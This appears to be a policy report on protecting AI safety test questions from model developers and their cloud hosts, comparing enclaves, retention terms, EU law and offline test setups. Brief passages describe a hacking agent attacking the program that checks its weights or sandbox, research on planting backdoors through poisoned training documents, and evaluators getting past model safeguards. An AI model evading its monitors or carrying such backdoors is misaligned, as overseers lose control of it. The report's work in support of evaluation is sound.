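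The third weakness is Google's role in the attestation, which falls short of the framework's own rule that each participant should verify the report independently. Google could run the test on an unprotected machine and falsely report that it was protected, without needing hidden code or a back door. AVERI should close this gap first by checking the chip makers' original reports itself, because open code and a perfect rebuild don't help if Google can report the right measurement from a machine that is running something else.

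Closing all three would still leave the physical attacks on enclaves, which are easiest for a company that owns the building, and some doubt about whether AVERI tested the right model. The attestation describes the software, but the weights arrived separately, so Google could in principle have supplied a more cautious version of Gemini. To address this, the enclave could hash the weights and Google could publish the hash, as in South and colleagues' scheme. AVERI could also send the same harmless prompts to the enclave and to the public API and compare the replies. They won't match perfectly, because identical models can give slightly different results on different runs, a problem *DiFR* tries to handle.

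Isaac and colleagues' statement is therefore true if Google's software and services worked as Google describes. The pilot is an improvement on the API. An accidental leak would need a fault in software that the participants had set up to prevent one. A deliberate leak would need Google employees to tamper with a system that their colleagues had promoted in public, and to keep quiet about it. The pilot therefore gives good protection against accidents, but it adds little to Google's word as protection against a leak ordered by its management.

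The easiest improvement may be to run the same test on a rival's cloud and have that rival verify the attestation, so that Google would need a competitor's help to fake it. The 2024 trial kept the host separate from the developer, but its material was public. No published test has yet used real secrets on a host with no tie to the developer.

### Larger models, agents and long transcripts

The pilot's model fit on one GPU. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 such GPUs, not counting working memory. Trask and colleagues name large groups of connected enclaves as their next step. In its report on the 2024 trial, OpenMined warns that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a group could reveal proprietary details of a model, so developers may be the ones who hesitate to take that step.

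Part of this step now looks manageable. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. The model ran on eight H200 GPUs in enclave mode, which made ordinary use 5 to 7% slower than without it. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service, so the figure may understate the slowdown.

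The same test also let the evaluator look inside the model, which an API doesn't allow. AISI's tool vllm-lens copies out the model's internal activity as each layer runs. With the tool attached, the enclave slowed the model by 33 to 38%, because the tool doesn't work with the recorded sets of commands that otherwise keep an enclave's slowdown small. The total slowdown from using both was larger. In the set-up for which McCann-Sayles and Verma give times, a request took 0.445 seconds normally and 2.168 seconds with the enclave and the tool, almost five times as long. Most of the difference came from turning off the recording, which slows the model with or without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could keep the recording on for most layers.

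Agent tasks are harder to run this way, because a hacking challenge needs a target system, tools and hundreds of commands, whereas the pilot only exchanged prompts and replies. If the target is on an ordinary machine at the same host, the host can read the flag. The evaluator could put the target in a second enclave, or keep it on its own premises and exchange only commands and outputs with the model over an encrypted connection. The second option would keep the flag and the target's files on the evaluator's premises until the model found them. But it gives the developer's closed code a permanent connection to the outside, so the evaluator would have to make sure the connection led only to its own machine.

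Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain such agents. They write that if a model tried to alter its own weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This seems too optimistic, because the hash covers only what loads at the start. The machine would halt only if another program kept checking for changes and could stop it, and a capable hacking agent might attack that program first.

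Elicitation is slow if both sides have to approve every change. At the 2024 trial's pace, 50 revisions of a test program would keep two organisations on a call for more than 22 hours. The developer could instead approve one general program that accepts any prompt, and let the evaluator work freely. But an outsider could then attack the model, perhaps with its safeguards off, and the developer would have no record of the replies. AVERI may have been easy to trust with that access. A developer would probably want limits on the volume of replies, and a log that neither side could open alone.

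A double-blind run protects the test material only during the run, and the evaluator still has to store it safely afterwards. AVERI's staff read the replies after decrypting them outside the enclave, and every evaluator that works this way ends up with readable transcripts on its own systems. If those systems are in a tied host's cloud, the host gets another chance to read the questions.

A language model could do some of the reading inside the enclave. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a forum post, proposes running an open-source model there as an auditor, which would examine private records and report only what the parties had agreed to release. In an agent test, it could read thousands of pages and return a score with a short list of incidents. But the evaluator would have to trust the model's judgement, and staff would still want to read the strangest transcripts themselves.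 The model's memory access patterns can also reveal the text it reads, as *TDXRay* showed for Intel's chips.

In March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement between the US government's CAISI and the non-profit OpenMined. They plan to use PySyft and its successors for evaluations in which the data, the model or the test must stay confidential, for reasons that include national security. The results should feed into voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems.

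The announcement names no developer, host or chip. Its example of something to measure is AI's effect on workers' productivity, which is very different from an unreleased model's hacking skill. The agreement doesn't commit any company to a double-blind test. But CAISI would be a good organisation to run the missing experiment, because it already tests models under agreements with developers and could ask one of them to bring its weights to an enclave on someone else's cloud.

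## What contracts, codes and laws forbid

Double-blind testing is still at the pilot stage, so an evaluator of a closed model usually has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the test prompts. The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers are public and show the limits such a promise tends to have, though AISI and CAISI negotiate their own terms, which may well be stricter.

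### Zero retention and its exceptions

Only eligible API customers can get zero retention, and OpenAI must approve each one, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI may keep other customers' prompts and replies for up to 30 days in logs it uses to look for abuse. It doesn't train on either group's API data unless the customer agrees.

The arrangement does not cover some features. OpenAI can store uploaded files, batches of requests, fine-tuning jobs and material on its evaluation service until the customer deletes them. This matters to AISI, whose fine-tuning material can include answers as well as questions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists similar exceptions, such as 29 days of storage for batches. Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the API to block these features, so a researcher who sent a large test as a batch could lose the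 arrangement's protection without getting an error message.

The exception for suspected abuse is a bigger problem for a safety evaluator than for a bank, because evaluators ask about weapons and hacking on purpose. Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and replies for up to two years, and it also keeps the flagging software's results. If the software flagged half of the 300 questions in the earlier example, Anthropic could keep 150 of them, probably including the most sensitive. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read whatever its software flags. An evaluator's own contract needs to remove these exceptions, or at least keep flagged prompts away from anyone who trains models.

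In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its strongest models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Evaluators do much the same during elicitation. Under these terms, on the last day of a four-week test, Anthropic would still have every prompt sent since the first day.

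Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that companies including Microsoft restricted internal use of the models because of the data retention rule. So one of the three big cloud hosts was itself reluctant to let another company keep its prompts for a month.

Both developers have since designed ways to watch for misuse without holding customers' content themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. Software looks for patterns across requests and sends OpenAI a narrow warning without the prompts. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud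 account, and the warnings go to the customer.

For AISI, that cloud account would probably be on AWS. The new system would then move its prompts from Anthropic's servers to those of a company that owns about a seventh of Anthropic, and their secrecy would depend on who held the keys. Even under the standard terms, the choice of route decides which company ends up with the prompts:

| How the evaluator reaches one of Anthropic's strongest models | Where the retained prompts are |
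|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | With Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock (Amazon's model catalogue) | In Amazon's cloud |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | In Google's cloud |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer storage | In the evaluator's account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft |

According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic also offers some customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models for their own internal business applications, but it can change or withdraw the offer. The offer excludes the Mythos models, which an evaluator of dangerous skills would most want to test because they have fewer safeguards.

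A court can override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, in The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal court in New York ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered API customers except those with zero retention, because there were no logs of theirs to keep.

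That duty ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still has to keep most of the logs it had already set aside, although the court let it delete most of those from requests made in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Without zero retention, a British evaluator would probably have had its saved logs deleted after all, but an American evaluator would not. OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can access the logs, so the order was of little use to its model developers. But the order did preserve logs that would otherwise have been deleted after 30 days, a risk evaluators avoid if OpenAI never stores their logs.

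### Whether an outsider can check

An evaluator can check its account's retention setting, but it can't inspect the developer's servers. Anthropic logs every time its staff read retained conversations, and those staff can't alter the log. Some customers can also get their own audit logs. These logs are useful for data that Anthropic says it holds, but they don't help much with a forgotten copy in an error report or debugging file.

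In the talk summary *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali describes privacy-preserving designs as offering "stronger, auditable guarantees" than policy alone. Tetali builds such systems at OpenAI and so has a reason to praise them, but the point about policy seems right. A zero-retention promise probably reduces accidental leaks, because the company's engineers will usually set up their systems to keep it. But an evaluator can rely on the promise as evidence that no leak has occurred only about as much as they trust the company.

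### What is public about the testing agreements

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests before and after release, joint research, and information-sharing that should lead to voluntary product improvements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from across government may take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the agreements are renegotiated versions of earlier voluntary deals.

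NIST's announcement doesn't include the text of the agreements. Its description doesn't specify whether a developer may log the government's prompts, who at the company may read them, or when the company must delete them. It also doesn't mention cloud hosting, although Google and Microsoft both sell that service.

The public account of AISI's arrangement with Google DeepMind is no more specific. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) announced a memorandum covering shared access to models, data and ideas, joint publications and technical discussions, but they didn't describe any terms for test questions or findings. Isaac later co-wrote the announcement of the double-blind pilot, so people at Google DeepMind clearly do think about this problem.

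The actual agreements are probably stricter than commercial terms. Abuse monitoring makes little sense when the developer has removed a model's safeguards so that the government can try to misuse it. But outsiders can't confirm this, and the FrontierMath dispute showed how much the details matter once they become public. Governments could publish the clause on prompt retention without revealing what they test or how, which they have good reasons to hide. People could then notice if a later version were weaker.

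Evaluators also share some findings deliberately. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes outside organisations giving Anthropic summaries of their initial findings so that it could reproduce them. An agreement should therefore require a record of what the evaluator shared and when. Otherwise, a developer found to know something it shouldn't could claim that the evaluator had disclosed it.

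### The European rules

The most specific public rule on evaluators' data is one sentence in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, agree to have qualified outsiders test their most advanced models, with some exceptions. They also promise not to undermine these tests by keeping or studying the evaluator's prompts and the model's replies, unless the evaluator has given "express permission".

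Unlike a zero-retention promise, this also rules out analysing prompts without saving them. It doesn't mention answer keys, grading rules or findings, presumably because the drafters had the API in mind. The parties could also disagree about what counts as "express permission". Anthropic, which has signed the Code, asks customers with zero retention to accept the 30-day terms in a dialogue box before they use its strongest models. A lawyer could argue that clicking to accept is express permission. An evaluator should state in writing that it isn't, or get Anthropic to authorise zero retention.

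*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. All three big cloud hosts have therefore accepted the sentence on test data, but as developers of models. Read literally, that sentence would also stop Amazon from analysing a test of Claude that an evaluator stores on AWS. Amazon could reply that the sentence concerns tests of a signatory's own models, and the surrounding text mostly supports that reading.

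The Code protects developers' secrets in much more detail than evaluators' secrets. To keep unreleased weights safe, it calls for strong encryption, a register of every copy and, where appropriate, enclaves with attestation. Outside evaluators must have security procedures and agree to protect commercial secrets. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, published by Compare the Cloud, quotes Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, who calls the risks of giving evaluators access "inadequately standardised". These risks include the theft of a model through its evaluator, which is a reasonable worry. But the Code protects the evaluator's prompts, which could leak to the developer, with only a promise and no technical requirement.

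The Code is voluntary. Signing it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Keeping an evaluator's prompts would break the Code, but the Commission could fine the company only if it had also breached the Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, evaluate models itself. Under Article 92, it can do so to check compliance when a company's documents leave doubts, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts for this and demand access through an API or by other technical means. A company that refuses can face the same fines.

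Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It protects companies' trade secrets and the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits. That could cover the AI Office's test questions while they are held by its contractors, perhaps including a cloud host. Neither article expressly requires a developer to delete prompts that the AI Office sends through its API, and the sentence in the Code is about evaluators that developers bring in themselves. The AI Office would be wise to ask developers to delete its prompts whenever it requests access.

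### The network's guidance and CAISI's search for a host

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the EU, issued *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators who run automated tests. It recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. It also tells evaluators to record which provider ran the model, and notes that providers differ in how they retain data.

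The guidance does not cover where evaluators should store their own material, but it tells them to keep full logs, including every prompt and reply and the grading model's records. That is good scientific practice, but it leaves a complete copy of the test on the evaluator's systems, possibly in the cloud of a host tied to the developer. The guidance excludes agent tests, attacks on safeguards and the writing of new tests, so the network may deal with storage in a later document.

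It recommends that evaluators tune their methods on 70–80% of the questions and leave the rest untouched until the final run, which incidentally limits what a developer can do during a test. With 400 questions, that means 280–320 for tuning and 80–120 for the score. The developer may receive the tuning questions many times over several weeks, but it doesn't see the others until the end, when it is too late to adjust a filter for them.

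CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that NIST was looking for a company to run open-weight models for CAISI's national security tests. The company would have to add new models quickly, run them accurately and avoid keeping the prompts and replies. Responses were due by 10 March, and NIST hoped to award a contract between April and June.

This is the right place for such a rule, because the host is the only outside company involved when an evaluator tests an open-weight model. But the reported requirements don't exclude companies with a stake in a developer, or specify how CAISI would check that the host had kept nothing. Asking bidders to disclose their ownership ties would cost little. Asking for an enclave would cost more and might deter some smaller companies, which are the least likely to have such ties.

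### Walls inside banks and audit firms

Finance has dealt with a similar conflict for decades. A bank's advisers may know about a planned takeover that its traders could profit from. American law requires brokers to maintain and enforce written policies against misusing such information. Banks typically give advisers and traders separate offices and computer systems, keep a watch list of companies whose secrets they hold, and have compliance staff approve and record conversations between the two groups.

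These barriers have failed at some of the largest firms, even though the firms had a legal duty, compliance departments and a regulator watching them. In 2003, ten of them agreed to pay about $1.4 billion after regulators accused them of letting investment banking interests influence supposedly independent research. In January 2024, Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million over leaks about clients' planned share sales. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also found that the bank had failed to enforce the barrier between the desk handling those sales and another trading division. These cases don't show how often the barriers fail, because they include only failures that regulators caught and pursued. The barriers may well stop far more leaks than they let through.

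American law bans auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Congress passed the ban after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. Congress also created a board to inspect audit firms.

That board later had a leak much like the one an AI evaluator fears. People at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, not by breaking into a computer but through former board staff who had joined the firm and a contact still at the board. KPMG staff then reviewed and altered their records for some of those audits before the inspections. KPMG's leadership learned of the leak from an internal source, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on training exams.

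The separate teams, approvals and logs that AWS and Google describe resemble a bank's information barrier. But there appears to be no specific legal duty for a cloud company to keep evaluators' files from its model division, and no regulator that inspects whether it does. Misuse is also harder to spot than insider trading. A model team that acts on a leaked test just gets a better score, whereas a trader who acts on a tip has to buy or sell something, which leaves a record that investigators can compare with the date of the news.

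A cloud company could still borrow some of the banks' methods. It could put the evaluator's account on a watch list, bar anyone with access to the account from joining a model team for a year, and have compliance staff outside both divisions review the access logs. The watch list would have to be secret, since a new entry might reveal that a government had started testing an unreleased model. None of this would stop a decision by the chief executive, who runs both divisions.

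### What a contract adds when a breach is hard to detect

Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and an evaluator would struggle to calculate the loss from a leaked test. It could add up the cost of writing new questions, but not the harm from a wrong safety result. The contract can instead set a sum in advance. If a host would gain G from reading the tests and the evaluator has a chance p of proving it, the penalty has to be more than G/p to deter a company that cares only about money. For a gain of £5 million and a 2% chance, the penalty would have to be more than £250 million.

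English courts won't enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, and a host might refuse to agree to that much anyway. Raising the chance of proof to 20% would bring the figure down to £25 million. So an evaluator may do better to bargain for ways of detecting a breach than for a bigger penalty. The matched-halves test could give a first warning of a large leak, but the evaluator would need records from inside the host to prove who was responsible.

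An audit right should specifically cover the host's access logs. A general report on the host's controls, like the review of AWS's Nitro system, can show that the design is sound, but not who opened a particular evaluator's files. The contract could let an independent specialist check at short notice who could access the evaluator's storage, who did, and whether any of them worked with a model team. The host will object that its logs also contain other customers' information, so the specialist could work on the host's premises and report only on the evaluator's account.

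Logs are weak evidence if the host can edit them after a complaint. The host could therefore send the evaluator a hash of each day's access log. In a dispute, it would have to produce logs that matched the hashes, and even a small edit would break the match. The hashes wouldn't reveal an access that the system never recorded, so the contract should also treat a missing log as a breach in itself. The evaluator would then only have to prove that the log was missing.

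A host would probably need several people to misuse a test, so staff who report wrongdoing may be the best source of proof, as they were at KPMG. The contract can require the host to exempt such reports from its confidentiality agreements, name a contact at the evaluator and ban retaliation, none of which burdens a host that doesn't misuse tests.

The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which the Code's recitals cite, to people who report breaches of the Act. But the chairs of the group that drafted the safety chapter called current protections limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel, which it did in November 2025. An Amazon engineer in Seattle who reported a colleague for opening AISI's files might not be reporting a breach of the Act, though, so AISI would have to get protection for the engineer written into its contract with Amazon.

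## Running tests on machines the developer does not control

An evaluator wouldn't need to watch its host so closely if the host never held the test. It could keep the test files on its own machines, or on machines borrowed from a university or another part of government. Ideally, the developer would send its model to those machines too, so that the questions never left them. NIST, the US standards institute that CAISI belongs to, has tested face recognition software this way for about twenty years.

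### How NIST tests face recognition

In its 2006 test, NIST already used data that no developer had seen. The main programme now runs continuously. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain the rules, and NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) contains the terms that developers sign. A test goes like this:

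1. The developer adapts its software to an interface that NIST publishes, so that NIST's programs can feed it images and collect the results.
2. The developer runs the software on a few validation images. It then sends NIST the outputs and the software, which it has compiled (so that NIST doesn't get the source code), encrypted and signed.
3. NIST runs the same images on its own cluster of computers and checks that the outputs match. These images may look quite different from the real test images, and NIST says they are no use for training.
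4. NIST times the software and then runs it on the hidden images. The software may use the computer's main memory and nothing else. If it tries to contact a server, NIST stops all tests for that organisation, deletes its reports and may make the violation public.
5. NIST publishes the error rates under the developer's name.

The developer gets its scores without seeing the hidden images. In return, NIST promises to use the software only for the agreed test and not to share it without written permission.

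A developer can still learn from scores alone. If it submits two versions and the second does better, it knows which change suits NIST's images. Grother and colleagues give this as one reason for accepting a submission only every four months. Neurotechnology, a participating company, reports that the main track now accepts several algorithms every three months. In a separate test on video, described in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), each developer could submit one algorithm, get a report card and then submit up to two more.

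This kind of tuning would matter more on a small safety test. Suppose a developer submits 15 equally good versions to a 300-question test over five years, and each version is expected to get 60% right. The standard error of each score is at most 2.8 points, so luck alone could make the best of the 15 scores nearly 5 points too high. A developer that also learned which changes helped could gain more.

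The tests also don't show that customers get the same version of the software that NIST tested. Under the 2021 terms, the software doesn't have to be for sale, and NIST's validation step confirms only that it behaves the same way at NIST as it did at the developer's office. An AI developer could similarly send an evaluator a more cautious model than the one it planned to sell.

Good hidden data is also hard to find. NIST would like new test sets of selfies and driver's licences but can't get suitable images, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*. The choice of images also affects how vendors rank. ROC (2024), a face recognition company, found that only two vendors were in the top ten on every benchmark. One of them had the second-lowest average error but appeared fifth in NIST's online table, because the table sorts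 by error on visa and border photographs.

The programme also depends on one organisation's computers and budget. NIST paused its tests from early August to 8 September 2025 to update its computers, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions*. It suspended them again during that autumn's government shutdown, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*. A face recognition company can usually wait a month for a score, but a month is too long for an evaluator that gets a model two weeks before its release.

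### NIST's newer tests on blind data

In July 2026, NIST launched a broader programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral host. Outside experts supply a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores. The experts learn how well the leading models do their task without running a test themselves, so the programme could be a cheap way for NIST to get new questions. But each expert keeps a copy of the data, which NIST's security does not protect.

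AITE is still very small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests:

- 641 trials on measurements of quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices
- 10,000 trials on images of the human genome
- 3,000 trials on video frames that may show a public emergency

NIST's *AITE Test Results* publishes scores for only one model, an unnamed open-source example. Its average error rate on the genome test was 0.56. If that is the plain average of the false-alarm and miss rates, the model did slightly worse than random guessing, so the result is more useful as a check of the testing system than as information about AI.

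AITE couldn't yet replace a government safety test. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, which doesn't suit an urgent test before a release. According to the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST protects data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive but unclassified material. Questions about weapons may need more protection.

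NIST also accepts any model that fits its interface, and its public documents don't make clear whether a company with a closed model would have to hand over the weights. If the company could connect its own servers instead, the blind data would start leaving NIST as soon as the first question was sent.

### Why frontier developers keep their weights

Neurotechnology counts 451 developers in NIST's current table for face verification, and each had to send its software to the government. But Trask and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had handed over its weights for a secret test.

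One reason for the difference is that anyone who stole a frontier model's weights could run the model without paying and train away its safeguards. NIST promises to protect face recognition software as carefully as its own confidential information, and with at least "a reasonable degree of care". A frontier developer would want much stronger protection before handing over its weights, which are its main asset.

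The commercial incentives differ too. Biometric Update calls the NIST tests a primary yardstick of performance and a key source of marketing validation, so a vendor that skips them probably loses sales. A bank choosing between Claude and Gemini is much less likely to ask whether AISI held the weights during its test. AISI's testing is also voluntary, so AISI has little power to insist on holding the weights.

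Without the weights, an evaluator has to use the API, so moving its own files does nothing for the questions in use.

Open-weight models are easy to test on machines the developer does not control. Nextgov/FCW mentions that CAISI examined a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. But an evaluator normally gets the weights when everyone else does, so it still needs the developer's help to test a model before release.

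### What the UK government is looking for

In January 2026 the UK government invited companies and researchers to suggest ways of protecting AI models and data. UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) sets out the questions for a joint programme run by AISI, its parent department and the National Cyber Security Centre. The document lists eight possible research areas, and four of them would help an evaluator directly:

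| Research area | What it could do for an evaluator |
|---|---|
| Controlled links between systems with different levels of trust ("cross-domain solutions") | Let prompts out and replies in, and block everything else |
| Digital rights management for models | Let a developer lend its weights with less risk that someone copies them |
| Proof of which software and weights a system is running | Show that the test used the approved version of the model |
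| More verifiable enclaves, with better resistance to side channels | Stop the machine's owner from working out the prompts by watching memory use |

The other four areas are cryptography, monitoring of the fast connections between chips, better records of what AI systems do, and defences against people who extract a model's secrets through its replies. Better records would help an evaluator investigate a leak.

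The government invited cloud companies, among others, to say how mature each method was, how long it would take to deploy and how much it would slow a system down. It evidently doesn't think it can buy a finished solution today. Its main concern was attackers who steal weights or sensitive data. Test questions would count as sensitive data, but the document doesn't discuss tests, or a cloud company that owns part of the developer under test.

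If the methods matured, a developer could install its model on a machine that AISI owned, and the hardware would stop AISI from copying the model. That would improve on the 2026 double-blind pilot, which ran in Google's cloud. The developer, rather than AISI, would then have to worry about physical attacks, because AISI would control the building. The developer might reasonably ask to seal the machine or post its own guard beside it.

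### Isambard-AI

AISI already uses Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer, for some of its research. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes two projects run on it. In one, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that it takes roughly 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden weakness in a model during training. In the other, Geodesic Research and AISI studied whether stories about deceptive AI in the training text make a model deceptive.

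Both projects involved training models, and neither needed a secret test or a developer's closed weights. A limited search found no public account of AISI testing a closed frontier model on Isambard-AI or storing its test questions there. But such work would fit the machine's purpose. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description* covers AI safety research and use by public bodies, and names the AI Frontier Taskforce, AISI's predecessor.

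The machine is easily large enough. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, it has 5,448 chips in 1,362 groups of four, and each group has about 864 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would need at least two groups, and a few more if the weights had to fit in the GPUs' fast memory, which is still well under 1% of the machine.

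Getting access may be harder, because every call so far has had more applicants than places. The government promised AISI priority, which should help. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports plans for another national AI supercomputer, costing £750 million, but it isn't due until 2030.

Isambard-AI would be a poor place to store the question bank under the terms that ordinary users accept. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* exclude any work above OFFICIAL, the lowest of the UK's three classification levels. Users may process material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE only if they add adequate controls themselves. The university makes no backups of users' data and limits its liability to £1,000 in most cases. It may share users' material with UKRI, which funds the machine, and may also disclose it when a government authority requires it. AISI may well have stricter terms.

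Having a machine in Bristol also doesn't guarantee AISI access to a model to test. Hazell writes that in June 2026 a US export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, and that Anthropic switched them off for every customer, including on AWS. Moving AISI's files to another host wouldn't have restored access. Borrowed weights might not have helped either, since an order against foreign use could presumably cover a copy in Bristol. AISI could have kept testing any open-weight model it had already downloaded.

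### Classified sites and isolated clouds

CAISI may already have access to a stronger option. NIST wrote that CAISI's May 2026 agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW reported this as a plan to test the models there, which goes further than NIST's wording.

A classified network normally has no connection to the public internet, so testers working on one can't simply call a developer's API. Either the developer brings its weights inside, or the government builds a tightly controlled link to the developer's servers. The prompts can stay inside if the weights are there too, but with a link the developer still receives every prompt, and the classified building protects only the rest of the test. NIST's announcement doesn't make clear which arrangement NIST intends.

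A national laboratory could offer the same protection, and the large ones already have weapons specialists, guards and supercomputers. A developer might trust a laboratory more than an evaluator's office. But everyone who worked on the test would need a security clearance, which can take months. Staff would have to check each new tool and carry it in. The findings might also become classified, making them hard to share with the public, other countries' institutes or even the engineers who have to fix the model.

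Cloud companies, including the three big ones, also sell governments clouds that are cut off from the internet. Isolation protects well against accidental leaks, because a shared logging system can't carry a prompt from a sealed data centre into a training set. It also makes theft harder if the government controls physical access and inspects what leaves. But the cloud company usually still supplies the software and many of the staff. If Gemini were tested in Google's isolated cloud, fewer people would have access to the test than in its ordinary cloud, but they would still be Google employees.

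### A different host for each developer

An evaluator could also spread its tests over several ordinary clouds, running each developer's tests on a cloud whose owner has no stake in that developer. For example, it might run the GPT tests on Google Cloud and the Gemini tests on Azure.

Testers of Claude can't avoid Anthropic's investors by moving to another big cloud provider, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in the company. Azure might be the least bad choice if Microsoft's stake is small.

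The bigger problem is that evaluators ask different models the same questions so that they can compare the scores. If an evaluator puts 300 questions for GPT on Google Cloud and the same 300 for Gemini on Azure, Google can read the Gemini test in the GPT files. Using three cloud hosts tied to developers instead of one would let three companies read the test. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to write a separate test for each developer, and could then no longer compare the scores directly.

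A smaller cloud company with no shares in any developer would avoid the ownership problem. The evaluator should still ask who the company's biggest customers are, because a company that rents most of its chips to one developer has a strong reason to keep that developer happy.

### Letting only the prompts out

An evaluator can do a lot without moving its whole platform or asking developers for anything. Take the earlier example of 400 questions, 300 of which go to each of three unreleased models. The evaluator could organise the test like this:

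1. Staff write and store all 400 questions, with the answers and grading rules, on a server in their own building. The server has no internet connection.
2. On the day of the test, they copy the 300 prompts to a second machine, the gateway. They leave out the answers and replace topic labels with random numbers.
3. The gateway sends the prompts to the three developers and saves the replies. Its settings let it reach those three APIs and nothing else.
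4. Staff move the replies to the offline server and wipe the gateway.
5. A simple program marks the questions that have exact answers. Experts mark the rest, or an open-weight model does it on a machine in the same building.
6. Staff write the findings on the offline server.

A host that read everything it could would now see only the 300 prompts sent to the model it built and that model's 300 replies. If the developer it partly owns runs its model on the host's machines, the host could also see that model's 300 replies. It would no longer see the answer key, the 100 unused questions, the findings or the unrelated developer's replies. If the evaluator also keeps on the offline server its notes on how it got past each model's safeguards, the host would no longer see those either.

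The secret part of such a test is small. At 1,000 words each, all 900 replies come to about 5 megabytes, which a single server can hold. Checking them against an answer key takes almost no computing power. Only an open-weight grading model would need a good GPU.

Hacking tests are more complicated because the model has to reach its target during the test, so the target can't be on the offline server. The evaluator could run the target on a separate machine in the same building, using AISI's package for Proxmox, and connect it to the model through the gateway.

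The evaluator could model the gateway on the Connect layer in AISI's Engineering Playbook rather than design it from scratch. Connecting a sealed server to the outside world is harder, which is presumably why the UK government put such links at the top of its list. Staff can carry the files across on an encrypted drive, which is slow but simple. They need to check the drive for malware on the way back, especially after testing models that can write it.

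Everyday office software can put confidential material on the developer's machines even when the tests run elsewhere. If the evaluator's email runs on Microsoft's cloud, emailing a draft finding to a minister puts it on Microsoft's machines. Automatic backups, shared documents and transcripts of video calls can have the same effect.

| Option | What it hides from a tied host | What it hides from the developer | Main cost | What it asks of the developer |
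|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the evaluator's machines | Everything | Everything except the results it gets | Chips, and strong protection for the weights | Its weights |
| Open-weight model on a government supercomputer | Everything | Everything except the results it gets | Waiting for chips | Nothing more, once the weights are public |
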